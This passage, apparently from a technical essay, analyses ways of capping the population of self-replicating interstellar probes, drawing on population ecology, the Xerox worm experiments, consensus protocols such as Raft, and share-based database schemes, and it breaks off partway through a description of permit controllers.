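The station could also send the order early. With a delay of 10,000 years, it would have to send it when the reports showed only 131,072 probes, relying on a forecast that twenty more doublings would bring the fleet exactly to the cap. Small errors in the forecast grow along with the fleet. If the doubling time fell to 450 years after the last report, the fleet would reach 4.7 times the cap, and if it rose to 550 years, the fleet would stop at 28 per cent of the cap (own calculation).

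### Halting an advancing front

Growth is much slower if each star gets only one probe, because only the probes near the outer edge of the settled region have anywhere to send a copy. That edge moves outward at some fraction β of the speed of light.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a station at the starting point orders a halt when it detects the front 10,000 light-years away. The signal it detects took 10,000 years to arrive, so the front is by then at 11,000 light-years. The order gains 0.9 light-years on the front each year, so it catches the front after 11,000/0.9 ≈ 12,222 years, at a distance of 12,222 light-years from the station.

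The same steps work for any speed. If the station sees the front at radius R, the front is really at R(1 + β) when the order leaves. The order closes this gap at a speed of 1 − β, so it catches the front at

R × (1 + β)/(1 − β).

The number of probes grows with the cube of this ratio if the stars fill a sphere evenly. It grows with the square once the front reaches the top and bottom of the Galaxy's thin disc and can only spread sideways (own calculation).

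| Speed of the front (β) | Final radius ÷ R | Final number ÷ number within R, thin disc | The same, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 361 | 6,859 |

Most published plans belong near the top of the table. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) proposes ships that travel at a hundredth of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light-years. With 1,000 years for replication at each stop, the front moves at 10/11 of the ships' speed, and the excess in a thin disc is 3.7 per cent (own calculation). *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* gives Tipler's estimates for searching the whole Galaxy as 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the probes' speed. These times imply fronts at 2.5 per cent of light speed or less, and an excess of at most 11 per cent (own calculation).

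Even Freitas's faster ships would spread slowly if each flew only to the next star. They would cover the 6.3 light-years in about 50 years and then spend 1,000 years preparing and building the first copy, so the front would advance at 0.6 per cent of light speed.

Slow expansion therefore makes a census tolerable, though not exact. With a cap of a billion, an excess of 3.7 per cent is still 37 million probes too many. (In the running example, the cap roughly equals the number of stars, so a strict rule of one probe per star would enforce it without any census.)

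An early order works better here than it does for a fleet that multiplies freely. At β = 0.1, the station should send the order when it sees the front at 82 per cent of the permitted radius. If the front then unexpectedly doubled its speed, a fleet in a thin disc would exceed the cap by about half, far less than a million-fold excess (own calculation). If the order goes out too early, the makers can correct the shortfall, because the number of probes no longer changes once the fleet has stopped. The reports eventually give the station the exact total, and it can then authorise the rest.

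### A date or a radius fixed before launch

A stopping rule that every probe inherits from the first one needs no messages. The makers could forbid copying after a certain date or beyond a certain distance from home, so each probe would only have to check its own clock or position.

Option B of Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, in which the whole population stops at a set time, is a rule of this kind. In the running example, that time would be 18,500 years after launch, enough for 37 doublings. Slow clocks would be a minor problem. Even after 18,500 years of uninterrupted flight at 12 per cent of the speed of light, a ship's clock would be only about 134 years behind (own calculation), and the makers could correct for that.

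Uncertainty about the copying rate matters far more. A fleet that doubled every 450 years instead of every 500 would reach 17 times the cap by the stopping date, and one that doubled every 550 years would reach less than a tenth of the cap (own calculation). The date guarantees the cap only if the makers know the fastest rate at which any probe can copy. If they do, the date in effect gives each probe a share of the cap. With a fastest doubling time of 500 years, a probe with 5,000 years left may lead to at most 2^10, or 1,024, probes.

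A radius limit is less sensitive to error because its errors do not compound. At the density of stars near the Sun, a million stars lie within about 390 light-years. If the makers underestimated the density by a tenth, a fleet with one probe per star would exceed a cap of one million by about 11 per cent (own calculation).

However, a radius only limits where probes may copy, and one of Freitas's small moons could supply 40,000 ships, so the makers must also limit the number of probes at each star. A probe can check on arrival whether a star is already occupied, but by then two distant parents may both have built probes for it. Valdes and Freitas proposed assigning each region to a single parent, which prevents this duplication but brings back shares.

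### Slowing down as the count rises

A census can also do more than trigger a single halt. Under a living cap, the probes could copy more slowly as the reported total approached N, stop when it reached N, and resume when deaths brought it down again. Ecologists have a standard equation for populations that respond to old information in this way, the delayed logistic equation, which G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed in 1948. For probes, it reads

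dP/dt = *r* × P(*t*) × [1 − P(*t* − D)/N].

P(*t*) is the number of probes at time *t*, and *r* is their unrestricted growth rate, which equals 0.693/T, or 0.00139 per year in the running example. D is the age of the count when the probes act on it. The term in brackets slows growth and stops it when the old count equals N.

Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, illustrates the delay with the water flea *Daphnia*. The size of a brood probably depends on the food available when the eggs formed, not when they hatch. Many other young may hatch between those times, so in an extreme case the animals could fill all the vacant places well before reproduction stops.

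The outcome depends only on the product of *r* and D. The delays in the table are for a doubling time of 500 years (own calculation).

| *r* × D | Delay | Behaviour of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/e (0.368) | Under 265 years | Rises smoothly to the cap |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (1.571) | 265 to 1,133 years | Overshoots, then settles at the cap after ever smaller swings |
| Above π/2 | Over 1,133 years | Swings above and below the cap indefinitely |

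With a delay of 50,000 years, the fleet would need a doubling time of at least 22,000 years to settle at the cap and at least 94,000 years to avoid overshooting it (own calculation). The second figure is about a quarter of the doubling time needed to limit the excess to 10 per cent with a sudden stop order, because the brake starts to act long before the fleet reaches the cap.

Proving that the fleet always settles took much longer than finding the threshold. According to Liz (2014), in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited*, Hutchinson stated the π/2 threshold without proof, and N. D. Hayes later supplied one. But Hayes's proof covers only populations that start near N, and a probe fleet starts from a single probe. In 1955, Edward Wright proved that a population with any positive starting number settles at N if *r* × D is at most 3/2, and he conjectured that the same holds up to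 π/2. Van den Berg and Jaquette (2017) completed the proof of this conjecture in *A proof of Wright's conjecture*.

Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* that a family of brakes similar to Hutchinson's also leads to N from any start, as long as the product corresponding to *r* × D is at most 37/24, or about 1.54. In the running example, this allows a delay of up to 1,112 years (own calculation).

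A fleet that settles in the long run can still far exceed the cap first. When the fleet passes N, the census shows fewer than N probes for another D years, so growth continues, though below the full rate. The peak must therefore stay below N × 2^(D/T), which is 4.8 times the cap for a delay of 1,133 years (own calculation). Once the delay exceeds the threshold, the swings soon become large. With a delay of about 1,500 years, the highest number in each cycle is about forty times the lowest.

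The equation has had mixed success with real animals. Ruan describes how the ecologist A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years and saw their number rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. The equation reproduces these cycles only if the delay is set to about 9 days, but the real delay was about 15. A later model that treated adult flies separately gave the right delay.

For probes, the equation's main weakness is its assumption that a population above N shrinks. Probes do not fail just because they stop copying, so if each lasts 5,000 years, an excess may persist for thousands of years. Under a cumulative cap, the excess would be permanent.

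Natural losses make the fleet steadier. Liz adds a constant rate of removal to the equation, as in a fishery, and finds that the cycles then begin only at a longer delay. If one probe in 5,000 fails each year, that delay rises from 1,133 to 1,324 years, but the fleet settles at only 86 per cent of the cap (own calculation).

More recent counts would help more. Ruan shows that a population responding to both its present number and an old one settles, whatever the delay, if its response to the present number is at least as strong as its response to the old one. No probe can know the present total for the Galaxy, but probes in a small region can keep a fairly recent count of their own number. With a 500-year doubling time, a station could serve probes up to about 130 light-years away without overshoot, a region of about 39,000 stars (own calculation). The makers would then have to divide the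 cap into shares for about 3.5 million such regions, with a census in each.

### Estimates with a guaranteed accuracy

Computer scientists have methods, called size-estimation protocols, that tell every member of a changing network roughly how many members there are. Korman and Kutten (2013), in *Controller and Estimator for Dynamic Networks*, describe one in which no member's estimate is ever wrong by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of two and a network of 1,000 computers, it works as follows:

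1. The network counts its members exactly and sends the result, 1,000, to all of them.
2. Every member uses 1,000 as its estimate. A computer that wants to join or leave must first obtain a permit.
3. The protocol issues no more than 500 permits, so the true number stays between 500 and 1,500.
4. After at least 250 changes, the protocol stops issuing permits and the network counts again.

This guarantee holds however long messages take, because a late message only makes a computer wait longer for its permit. The average number of messages the protocol needs per change grows only with the square of the logarithm of the network's size, provided that changes are reasonably frequent.

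The permits make the count accurate. Korman and Kutten assume that computers join and leave only with permission, and their protocol does not handle sudden crashes. They contrast this with a "chaotic" network, where new members can appear between existing ones so rapidly that no message ever reaches its destination. A cumulative cap partly avoids the problem of crashes because dead probes stay in the count, but undelivered messages or permits could still be lost when a probe dies.

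Permits would greatly slow the growth of a galaxy-wide fleet. If the estimate of the fleet's size is accurate to within a factor of two, the fleet can grow by at most half between counts. If the farthest probes are 50,000 light-years from the station, each new count takes at least 100,000 years to collect and announce, so the fleet cannot double faster than about once every 171,000 years. A rougher estimate would help little, because under this protocol the fleet can never double between counts (own calculation). Any scheme in which distant probes vote on each copy would involve similar waits.

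Without permits, the station can only use what it knows about copying speed to work out a minimum and maximum for the number of probes built. Suppose it has received reports of P probes, all *d* light-years away, and their number doubles at most once every T years. The number built so far is then at least P and at most P × 2^(*d*/T). For probes 10,000 light-years away in the running example, the maximum is about a million times the minimum (own calculation).

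### The Xerox worm

Engineers have tried to hold a self-copying system at a set size by having its copies exchange reports. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, describe programs that ran on a network of more than 100 computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, many of them idle at night. A worm was a computation spread over several machines, and the part on each machine was called a segment. In the simplest version, every segment carried the number of machines the worm should occupy.

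The segments regularly sent their status to one another. If one stayed silent for too long, the others presumed it dead and removed it from their lists. They then assigned one machine to find an idle computer and load a copy of the program into it.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted the test program that normally ran on an idle machine, the worm soon loaded a copy of itself there and crashed the machine again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that new copies could not start properly. The worm stayed below its target size, so it kept searching for more machines. They stopped it with an emergency packet, a message they had prepared to halt every running copy, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

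If they were right about the cause, the worm correctly counted too few working segments and followed its rule to add more. Crashed copies sent no reports, so they never counted towards the target. A probe fleet under a living cap could fail the same way if parents kept replacing daughters that arrived broken. A cumulative cap would have limited the damage at Xerox, because it would have counted every copy loaded, working or not.

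Shoch and Hupp also found that a worm could grow too large even when every segment was working. Sometimes machine A could send messages to machine B but not receive any from it. One of them might then detect no problem while the other looked for a new segment. A break in the network had a similar effect. If somebody disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment lost contact with the other and replaced it, so there were two complete worms when the connection came back.

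The same rule would be dangerous for probes. If a fleet with a target of N split into five groups that could not communicate with one another, and each group rebuilt itself to N, the total would reach 5 × N (own calculation). Under the share rule, a break in communication would not add any probes.

It was hard to choose how long a segment had to be silent before it counted as dead. Some worm programs replaced a segment after one lost packet and later had to remove the surplus copy. Others reacted so slowly that they shrank until no segments were left. Distance makes this choice harder for probes. If one probe dies 1,000 light-years from another, its old reports keep arriving for 1,000 years, and a request to repeat a missing report takes 2,000 years to bring an answer.

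Shoch and Hupp eventually made the worms stable. They had the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully, and a segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others treated itself as faulty and shut down. A separate program, the "worm watcher", monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. After the test period, worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

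The watcher and the emergency packet worked because a message could cross the building much faster than the worm could spread, but a halt order sent across the Galaxy would not have that advantage.

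## Agreeing before each copy is made

The makers could forbid each probe to copy itself until a group of probes has agreed, so that an out-of-date total would do no harm. Databases use this kind of procedure, called consensus, to get separate machines to settle on one decision and to stay correct when computers crash or messages arrive late. Consensus would enforce the limit exactly at any distance, but each probe would have to wait for an answer before copying.

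### A leader and a majority

Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present a protocol called Raft, which they designed to be easier to follow than the older standard, Paxos. Raft keeps identical copies of a numbered list, the log, on several computers. For probes, each entry in the log could be a permission to build one copy. A fixed group of probes would act as voters, with one of them as leader, and each copy would go through four steps:

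1. A probe that wants to build sends a request to the leader.
2. The leader checks that the log holds fewer than N − 1 permissions (the first probe needed none), adds the request as the next entry and sends it to the other voters.
3. Each voter stores the entry and confirms.
4. Once more than half of the voters, including the leader, have stored the entry, it is final. The leader then tells the probe to build.

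The leader also sends regular signals to show that it is working. A voter that receives no signal for too long starts an election and gives it a higher number than any election it knows of. Each voter votes for at most one candidate per election and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A candidate needs votes from more than half the group to win.

Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. So for any final entry, at least one of the voters that elect a new leader has stored it, and the new leader's log must contain it too. An old leader that was only cut off cannot keep issuing permissions, because more than half of the voters have moved on to a later election and reject its messages.

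Ongaro and Ousterhout point out that slow messages and faulty clocks can stall Raft but cannot make its logs disagree. A group of five voters can lose any two and carry on. Probes could use the same rules if their makers lengthened the time a voter waits before starting an election. Ongaro and Ousterhout suggest 150 to 300 milliseconds, but probes would need years or millennia.

### How long a copy would wait

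Suppose the group is *d* light-years wide and the leader is in the middle. A request from the edge takes *d*/2 years to reach the leader. The leader's message to the voters and their replies together take up to *d* years, and the permission takes *d*/2 years to return. The whole exchange takes up to 2*d* years (own calculation).

| Width of the group | Wait for the leader's own copy | Wait for a copy at the edge | Doublings of 500 years in the longer wait |
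|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | up to 10 years | up to 20 years | 0.04 |
| 1,000 light-years | up to 1,000 years | up to 2,000 years | 4 |
| 100,000 light-years | up to 100,000 years | up to 200,000 years | 400 |

The leader needs replies from only half the voters, which shortens the wait a little. If the voters are spread evenly across a disc as wide as the Galaxy, with the leader at the centre, half of them lie within 71 per cent of the radius, and a probe at the edge waits about 170,000 years. Putting all the voters next to the leader would cut this to 100,000 years, the time a signal takes to reach the centre and return.

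A wait of 20 years hardly matters when a copy takes 500 years to build. But near the Sun, a sphere 10 light-years wide contains only about two stars, so a large fleet would have to be divided into a vast number of groups this size, each with its own share of the cap.

In a very widely spread group, the leader may break down before it can count the votes. If its machinery lasts 5,000 years, replies from voters more than 2,500 light-years away will arrive too late. Raft allows a crashed computer to restart from its stored data, so a replacement at the same star could take over the old leader's log and its single vote. Each replacement counts as one more probe under a cumulative cap.

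The leader can handle many requests at once, so the delay affects each copy but doesn't limit how many can be in progress. A probe could also request permission for its next thousand copies while it is still building the first, which would give it a share of the total limit. Some databases also get permission in advance. *Putting Consistency Back into Eventual Consistency*, by Balegas, Duarte and colleagues, describes how each server can agree with the others on a batch of future changes, then make them without further delay.

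### Simulations between planets

Researchers have simulated consensus in detail only as far as the distances between planets. In *Legible Consensus*, Mason (2026) simulated a version of Paxos on ten computers: five on Earth, one in low orbit, one on the Moon and three on Mars. Agreement took 0.183 seconds when a computer on Earth started the process, 0.131 seconds from orbit and 5.1 seconds from the Moon. Orbit was faster than Earth because the satellite was closer to the ground stations than the stations were to one another. The Moon's time is almost exactly four one-way trips of 1.28 seconds, because this version of Paxos needs two rounds of questions and answers.

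Every attempt that started on Mars failed. Agreement requires four one-way message trips, which take 744 seconds when Mars is 186 light-seconds away, and the simulated computers timed out before then. The paper gives their time limit as 500 milliseconds in one place and 500 seconds in another, but only the longer limit fits the results from the Moon. When Mars is farthest from Earth, agreement would take about an hour and a half (own calculation).

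Mason also simulated a blackout like the one that occurs when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. When each decision needed at least one computer in all four places, no attempt succeeded during the blackout. When computers on Earth could make every decision, Earth, the satellite and the Moon carried on as before, and only Mars could not take part. The strictest version required all five computers on Earth, so a single crash there stopped all shared decisions. When three of the five were required, 98 per cent of attempts succeeded during a blackout, even with two computers down.

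A probe fleet could concentrate its voters in one region in the same way. Nearby probes would get quick answers, while a distant one would wait at least the round trip and could build nothing if it lost contact. Mason suggests, as a future improvement, that Earth could delegate to more distant sites the right to make a bounded range of log entries.

*Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) also leaves some activity to each planet. Bitcoin has a fixed maximum number of coins, just as the fleet has a fixed maximum number of probes, and computers compete to add entries to its shared ledger. Signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so it is impractical for computers on both planets to compete on equal terms. The paper proposes that Mars check the ledger, make local payments and settle with Earth later.

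### Why a prompt rule must divide the budget

No protocol can let distant probes consult one another before copying and still copy immediately. The earlier proof that only shares can enforce the cap covered probes that never communicate, but it also applies to probes that constantly exchange messages, because a probe cannot tell from the messages it has already received what a distant probe is doing now.

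Suppose that A and B, with their descendants, may build R more copies between them. Call a rule prompt if a probe decides from the information it already has, without waiting for a reply about the copy in question. Now take a period so short that neither can receive any signal about what the other does during it. For probes 1,000 light-years apart, that is any period of less than 1,000 years. Every message and agreement that reached them before the period began stays the same, and only local conditions vary:

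- If A finds plenty of ore and B finds none, A builds *a* copies.
- If B finds plenty of ore and A finds none, B builds *b* copies.
- If both find plenty of ore, A cannot know about B's ore or B's copies in time. A has exactly the information it had when B found none, so it builds *a* copies again. For the same reason, B builds *b*.

In the last case the total is *a* + *b*. A rule that is always safe must allow for this case, and therefore

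*a* + *b* ≤ R.

The limits on how many copies A and B may each build before hearing from the other are therefore shares of R, even if the protocol calls them something else. With more probes, the sum includes one such limit for each probe.

The proof requires that A's local conditions can vary independently of B's. It still holds if both received a timetable or a random number beforehand, because that is part of what they already know and fixes how the copies are divided. A and B could also carry a pair of entangled particles whose measurements always give opposite results, and let those results decide who builds the last copy. This would work no better than a coin tossed before launch, although no record of the decision would exist before the measurement. A's chance of building still could not depend on whether B needs the copy, since that would amount to a signal, and the two chances would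 still add up to at most one.

The same inequality applies to Raft. Most of the budget sits in a reserve that no probe may build from until it receives permission. Each permission moves one unit from the reserve to a particular probe and travels no faster than light. Consensus can therefore change how the fleet divides its budget, and send permission to a probe that turns out to need it, but the fleet must still divide the budget.

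The same conflict occurs on Earth over much shorter delays. *Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient in Denmark with a prescription for one box of aspirin. The patient and an accomplice present it at two pharmacies at the same time. Both databases show one box remaining, so each pharmacy hands one over. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the designer must either prevent simultaneous sales or accept that the limit may fail. For simple numerical limits, they recommend dividing the limit into shares and consulting only when a share runs low. Goubault, Ledent and Mimram prove more generally that, for programs that communicate through shared objects, no design can force two processes running in parallel to detect each other.

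### Lost messages and crashes

Two theorems also limit what distant computers can do, but they rest on different assumptions. Gilbert and Lynch proved the CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). If a network may lose messages, no shared database can guarantee both that every read reflects the latest change and that every working computer answers every request.

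To prove it, Gilbert and Lynch divide the network into two parts and suppose that all messages between them are lost. Someone changes a value in one part, and someone else then reads it in the other. The second part has to answer without receiving the change, so it returns the old value.

The theorem sets no deadline for an answer, so long delays alone do not make it apply. A probe that gets permission after 200,000 years has still received an answer. Gilbert and Lynch show that computers with timers can give both guarantees as long as every message arrives within a known time. The theorem matters for probes when messages can be lost permanently, for instance because a relay has broken down. A probe that depends on consensus may then wait forever. Shares avoid this problem because they require a weaker kind of consistency than the one in the theorem.

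The second theorem, from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), is about crashes. It assumes that every message eventually arrives, but that nobody knows how long it will take and the machines have no clocks they can use to set time limits. Under these assumptions, every consensus protocol can run forever without a decision if even one machine may crash. As with the Xerox worm, the other machines cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

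Probes are in a better position, because they have clocks and know roughly how long a signal takes from a given star. Fischer and colleagues note that solutions exist when timing is predictable. The problem returns if a probe may stop for repairs for an unknown length of time. Even then, the fleet could stall below the cap but would not exceed it. Under Raft, for example, it could stall if the voters split their votes in one election after another, but the protocol makes this unlikely by having each voter wait for a random time before it stands.

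The inequality *a* + *b* ≤ R holds even if no messages are lost, no probes crash and all clocks are perfect, because it follows from requiring the probes to act before a signal could arrive.

### Consensus without a common clock

The usual standard of correctness for a shared database is linearizability. Every operation must appear to happen at a single instant between its start and finish, and all operations must fit into one order. This definition assumes a clock that is valid everywhere, which relativity rules out. In 2014, Seth Gilbert and Wojciech Golab therefore proposed a version based on cause and effect. Gilbert and Golab conjectured that several well-known algorithms would meet the new standard but gave no formal proofs, according to *Analyzing Linearizability in Relativistic Distributed Systems* (Aeini and Golab, 2026).

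The computer scientist Siddhartha Jayanti has since proved a general theorem, reported in Dartmouth's *Coordinating Computers In a Relativistic Universe* (2025). If an algorithm is correct in the classical sense, every observer will agree that it is correct, however fast the observers and the computers move, although observers may disagree about why. Aeini and Golab have also proved a stronger property for some algorithms, including the replicated state machine, a set of computers that all carry out the same list of commands. Raft maintains a list of this kind, so these results are encouraging for running consensus among probes, though they do not make it any faster.

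Two requests from distant probes may have no natural order, but the leader gives them one by writing them into the log as, say, entries 41 and 42. *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) argues that some part of any such system must create the order, because no single observer's view of events provides it.

Some protocols grant a lease, an exclusive right that ends after a fixed term, so that a holder that breaks down cannot block the others forever. Normally, only one machine may hold the lease at a time, and checking this, like checking a living cap, requires an agreed clock. *PaxosLease in Relativistic Inertial Frames* (Trencséni, 2026) instead requires that light from the end of one lease could have reached the next holder by the time its own lease begins. All observers agree on whether this condition is met.

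To guarantee it, the voters must wait longer than the term on the holder's clock. When the holder is moving away, each tick of its clock comes from farther off than the last, so the ticks reach a voter spread out by a factor of

*k* = √((1 + β)/(1 − β)),

where β is their relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 12 per cent of light speed, *k* is 1.13, and a voter must wait about 1,130 years before it treats a 1,000-year lease as over (own calculation). For probes that have landed, *k* is almost exactly 1.

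The rule works at any distance, but Trencséni starts the holder's timer when the holder first requests the lease, and the holder then needs two rounds of replies. If the holder is in the middle of a group 1,000 light-years wide, this can take 2,000 years, so the lease must last longer than that to be useful (own calculation). The lease's expiry also does not reveal how many copies the old holder built.

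### Faulty voters

Raft assumes that a faulty voter stops working. A damaged voter might instead keep sending messages and confirm two incompatible decisions. Suppose there are five voters and the limit allows one more copy. Two voters confirm that probe A may build it, two confirm that probe B may, and the fifth, which is faulty, confirms both. Each probe then has three of the five votes, so both build a copy.

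The makers can prevent this by requiring more confirmations. Let there be *n* voters, of which up to *f* may be faulty, and let *q* be the number of confirmations that a decision needs. Any two sets of *q* voters have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. At least one of these must be sound, so 2*q* − *n* must be at least *f* + 1. The faulty voters may also never reply, so *q* can be no more than *n* − *f*. Together, these conditions give

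*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

The group can therefore tolerate faults in fewer than a third of its voters. It needs four voters and three confirmations to tolerate one faulty voter, or three voters and two confirmations if the only possible fault is a crash. Computer scientists call arbitrary faults Byzantine, after a thought experiment about treacherous generals.

Requiring confirmation from two-thirds of the voters instead of half adds about 11,000 years to each round of replies, because in a disc as wide as the Galaxy, half of the voters lie within 71 per cent of the radius and two-thirds lie within 82 per cent (own calculation). The leader may be faulty too, so the voters must also compare what it sent them, which takes another exchange of messages across the whole group.

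### Voters created by copying

A majority is hard to define if every new probe gets a vote, because the number of voters grows during the voting. Suppose a leader in a group 1,000 light-years wide knows of 1,001 voters and collects 501 confirmations. If the fleet doubles every 500 years, there may be about 4,000 voters by the time the last replies arrive, and 501 is only an eighth of them. A rival leader could collect just as many confirmations from entirely different probes, and Raft's guarantee would fail because the two majorities would have no voter in common.

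Ongaro and Ousterhout solve this problem by having the voters decide on every change to the group. During a change, each decision needs separate majorities from the old group and the new one. A new probe can build up a voting record only after the existing voters have admitted it, and admitting it takes another long exchange of messages.

Copying also multiplies faults. Suppose 1,000 sound probes are waiting for permission to copy, and one more has a rule failure, an inherited fault that makes it and its descendants copy without permission. If every probe has a vote, nine doublings produce 512 faulty voters in 4,500 years. They make up just over a third of the total, too many for the protocol to tolerate. After one more doubling there are 1,024, and they outnumber the sound probes (own calculation). Probes that break the rule therefore gain voting power over those that obey it. This resembles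 a Sybil attack in computer science, in which one participant creates many false identities to win a vote.

The makers could name a fixed set of voters before launch and let no copy inherit a vote. Voters that wore out could be replaced, but each replacement could join only after the other voters had agreed to remove the one it replaced. Alternatively, each probe could have one vote for each unit in its share. A hand-off would then divide the parent's votes along with its permission, so the fleet would always have N votes in total, however many probes it contained. A probe that copied itself without permission would gain no votes unless it also falsified its share. This method requires the makers to divide the whole budget into shares before voting can begin.

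## Shares that are lost or left unused

Dividing the copy budget among probes protects the cap, but some probes may never use their shares because they are lost or land in a region with fewer stars than their parent probes estimated. Unused shares cannot push the fleet over a cumulative cap, but they can leave the fleet far smaller than its makers wanted.

### What losses cost

Suppose that every probe hands over half of its share, and that a fraction *l* of all ships never arrive. At each hand-off, half of the permission stays with the parent. The other half travels, and on average a fraction 1 − *l* of it arrives. The part that remains usable is therefore 1/2 + (1 − *l*)/2, or 1 − *l*/2. The running example takes 37 rounds of hand-offs, so the expected number of working probes, as a fraction of the cap, is

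(1 − *l*/2)^37.

| Ships that never arrive | Working probes, as a fraction of the cap | Number of working probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 135 billion |
| 1% | 83% | 114 billion |
| 10% | 15% | 21 billion |
| 50% | 0.002% | 3.3 million |

The figures in this paragraph are our own calculations. Losses accumulate because a unit of permission makes an average of 18.5 flights before reaching the probe that keeps it, and every flight must succeed. If the first probe built all the others itself, each unit would fly only once and a 10 per cent failure rate would reduce the fleet by 10 per cent, but building the fleet this way would take trillions of years.

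Losses matter most on early flights, because those probes carry the largest shares of the copy budget. The first daughter probe carries half, so if it is lost, the fleet ends up on average half as large as it would have been. Splitting that share between two ships would not change the average loss, but it would make losing the whole share less likely.

When a factory breaks down, its remaining share is also lost. Halving works well if all factories wear out after ten copies, but badly if they break down at random. If a tenth of all factories fail in every 500-year step, the average factory still lasts about 5,000 years, but the fleet builds only about 2 per cent of the probes it is allowed (own calculation).

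### Sending the share after the ship

The makers can avoid most of the losses in flight by launching each ship with a share of 1. The parent keeps the rest until the daughter reports a safe landing, then deducts half of its remaining share and transmits that half to the daughter. A ship that breaks up loses one unit instead of half of its parent's share. If 10 per cent of ships fail, about 90 per cent of the cap would end up as working probes, compared with 15 per cent when each ship carries half of its parent's share (own calculation).

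Waiting for permission to copy doesn't have to slow the fleet down. In Freitas's schedule, a probe spends its first 500 years after landing building a factory, and it doesn't need permission until the factory is finished. If the parent is within 250 light-years, the probe can send its report and receive the reply in that time.

Silence from the daughter is also harmless at this stage. If the daughter has landed with a broken transmitter, it holds a share of 1 and is not allowed to copy itself, so the parent can safely use the rest elsewhere.

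Lawyers and banks call a sum set aside in this way escrow. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) applied the idea to databases. For each quantity, the database tracks the lowest and highest values it could have, depending on which unfinished transactions succeed. Suppose a warehouse has 100 items and an unfinished order for 50 of them. The stock could end up as low as 50 or as high as 100. If a second customer orders 50 items on condition that at least 20 remain, the database rejects the order, because none would remain if the first order succeeded.

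A parent can keep the same kind of account. Once it has transmitted a share, it must assume the daughter received it, even without confirmation. It may repeat the message as long as each repeat names the same numbered units, but it may not give those units to any other probe.

### Permission in the wrong place

Even if every ship arrives, a parent may divide its share badly. Suppose it has a share of 1,000 units and gives 500 to each of two regions, one with 800 stars and the other with 200. After every star in the smaller region is filled, 300 units are left over, while the larger region runs out with 300 stars still unvisited.

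Such errors build up over many hand-offs, though some cancel out. If parents always halve their shares but one side has 60 per cent of the stars each time, one hand-off leaves 10 per cent of the permission unused. Twenty successive hand-offs leave about 34 per cent unused (own calculation).

One remedy is to hold some permission in reserve. Preguiça, Legatheaux Martins and colleagues (2003), in *Reservations for Conflict Avoidance in a Mobile Database System*, simulated eight travelling salespeople selling from a common stock of 300 items over 12 hours. The salespeople were out of contact with the central server about 30 per cent of the time, but each could confirm sales from a personal share of the stock. In one set of runs, the forecasts used to divide the stock were wrong by 55 per cent on average. When the server held back 60 per cent of the stock and gave it out on request, the salespeople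 could still confirm more than 85 per cent of the possible sales from their own shares.

Starting the salespeople with no shares worked surprisingly well. They asked for stock as they needed it, and could confirm more than 95 per cent of possible sales immediately, either from their shares or by contacting the server. This was much better than dividing the stock in advance using bad forecasts. The method would work less well for probes, because they can't get an answer from a distant server in about a second, as a salesperson with a working connection can. The makers would have to keep reserves in many places, each close to the probes it serves.

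Probes could also pass permission directly to one another. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* describes a "bounded counter" that does this for data centres. Every site keeps a table of how much permission each site has created, given to others and used. A site's own row changes only when that site creates, gives away or uses permission. Its copy of the table may not yet include a transfer from another site, but it always includes what the site has given away, so the site can underestimate its permission but not overestimate it.

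The researchers tested the bounded counter on three data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. A typical operation took 4 to 8 milliseconds. With a single central copy of the counter, operations took about 5 milliseconds for nearby users and 170 for distant ones. In another test, users drew down a stock of 6,000. An ordinary counter without shares let them exceed the limit, and the excess grew with the number of users, but the bounded counter never broke the limit. It was occasionally slow when a site had to fetch more permission, mostly as the stock ran out. A probe fleet's last few permits would probably also be the slowest to obtain.

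A longer version of *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* explains how the sites even out their holdings. A site that runs low asks one with more for half of the difference between them, and no site sends more than half of what it has in response to such a routine request. Each request includes the total that the asking site has already received from the other. If the other site has sent more than that, it ignores the request, so a repeated message doesn't cause a second transfer.

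Halving the difference suits data centres, which can repeat a request a fraction of a second later. It would be slow if the two regions in the example were 1,000 light-years apart. The larger region would receive 150 units, then 75, then 37, and would need nine requests to obtain 299 of the 300 spare units. Each request would take 2,000 years, for a total of 18,000 years. If the smaller region instead sent all its remaining units as soon as it filled its last star, they would arrive in 1,000 years (own calculation).

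Probes don't need a central authority to transfer permission to copy. In *Exo-Leasing* (2008), Shrira, Tian and Terry built a system that lets one salesperson give part of a reservation to another while both are out of contact with the server. Two neighbouring probes could transfer shares in the same way, without involving the probe that first issued them.

### Permit controllers

Reserves and transfers reduce waste, but they don't guarantee that the fleet will use any particular part of its budget. A permit controller does, under certain conditions. Korman and Kutten credit the idea to Afek, Awerbuch, Plotkin and Saks, whose (M, W)-controller follows two rules:

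- It never grants more than M permits.
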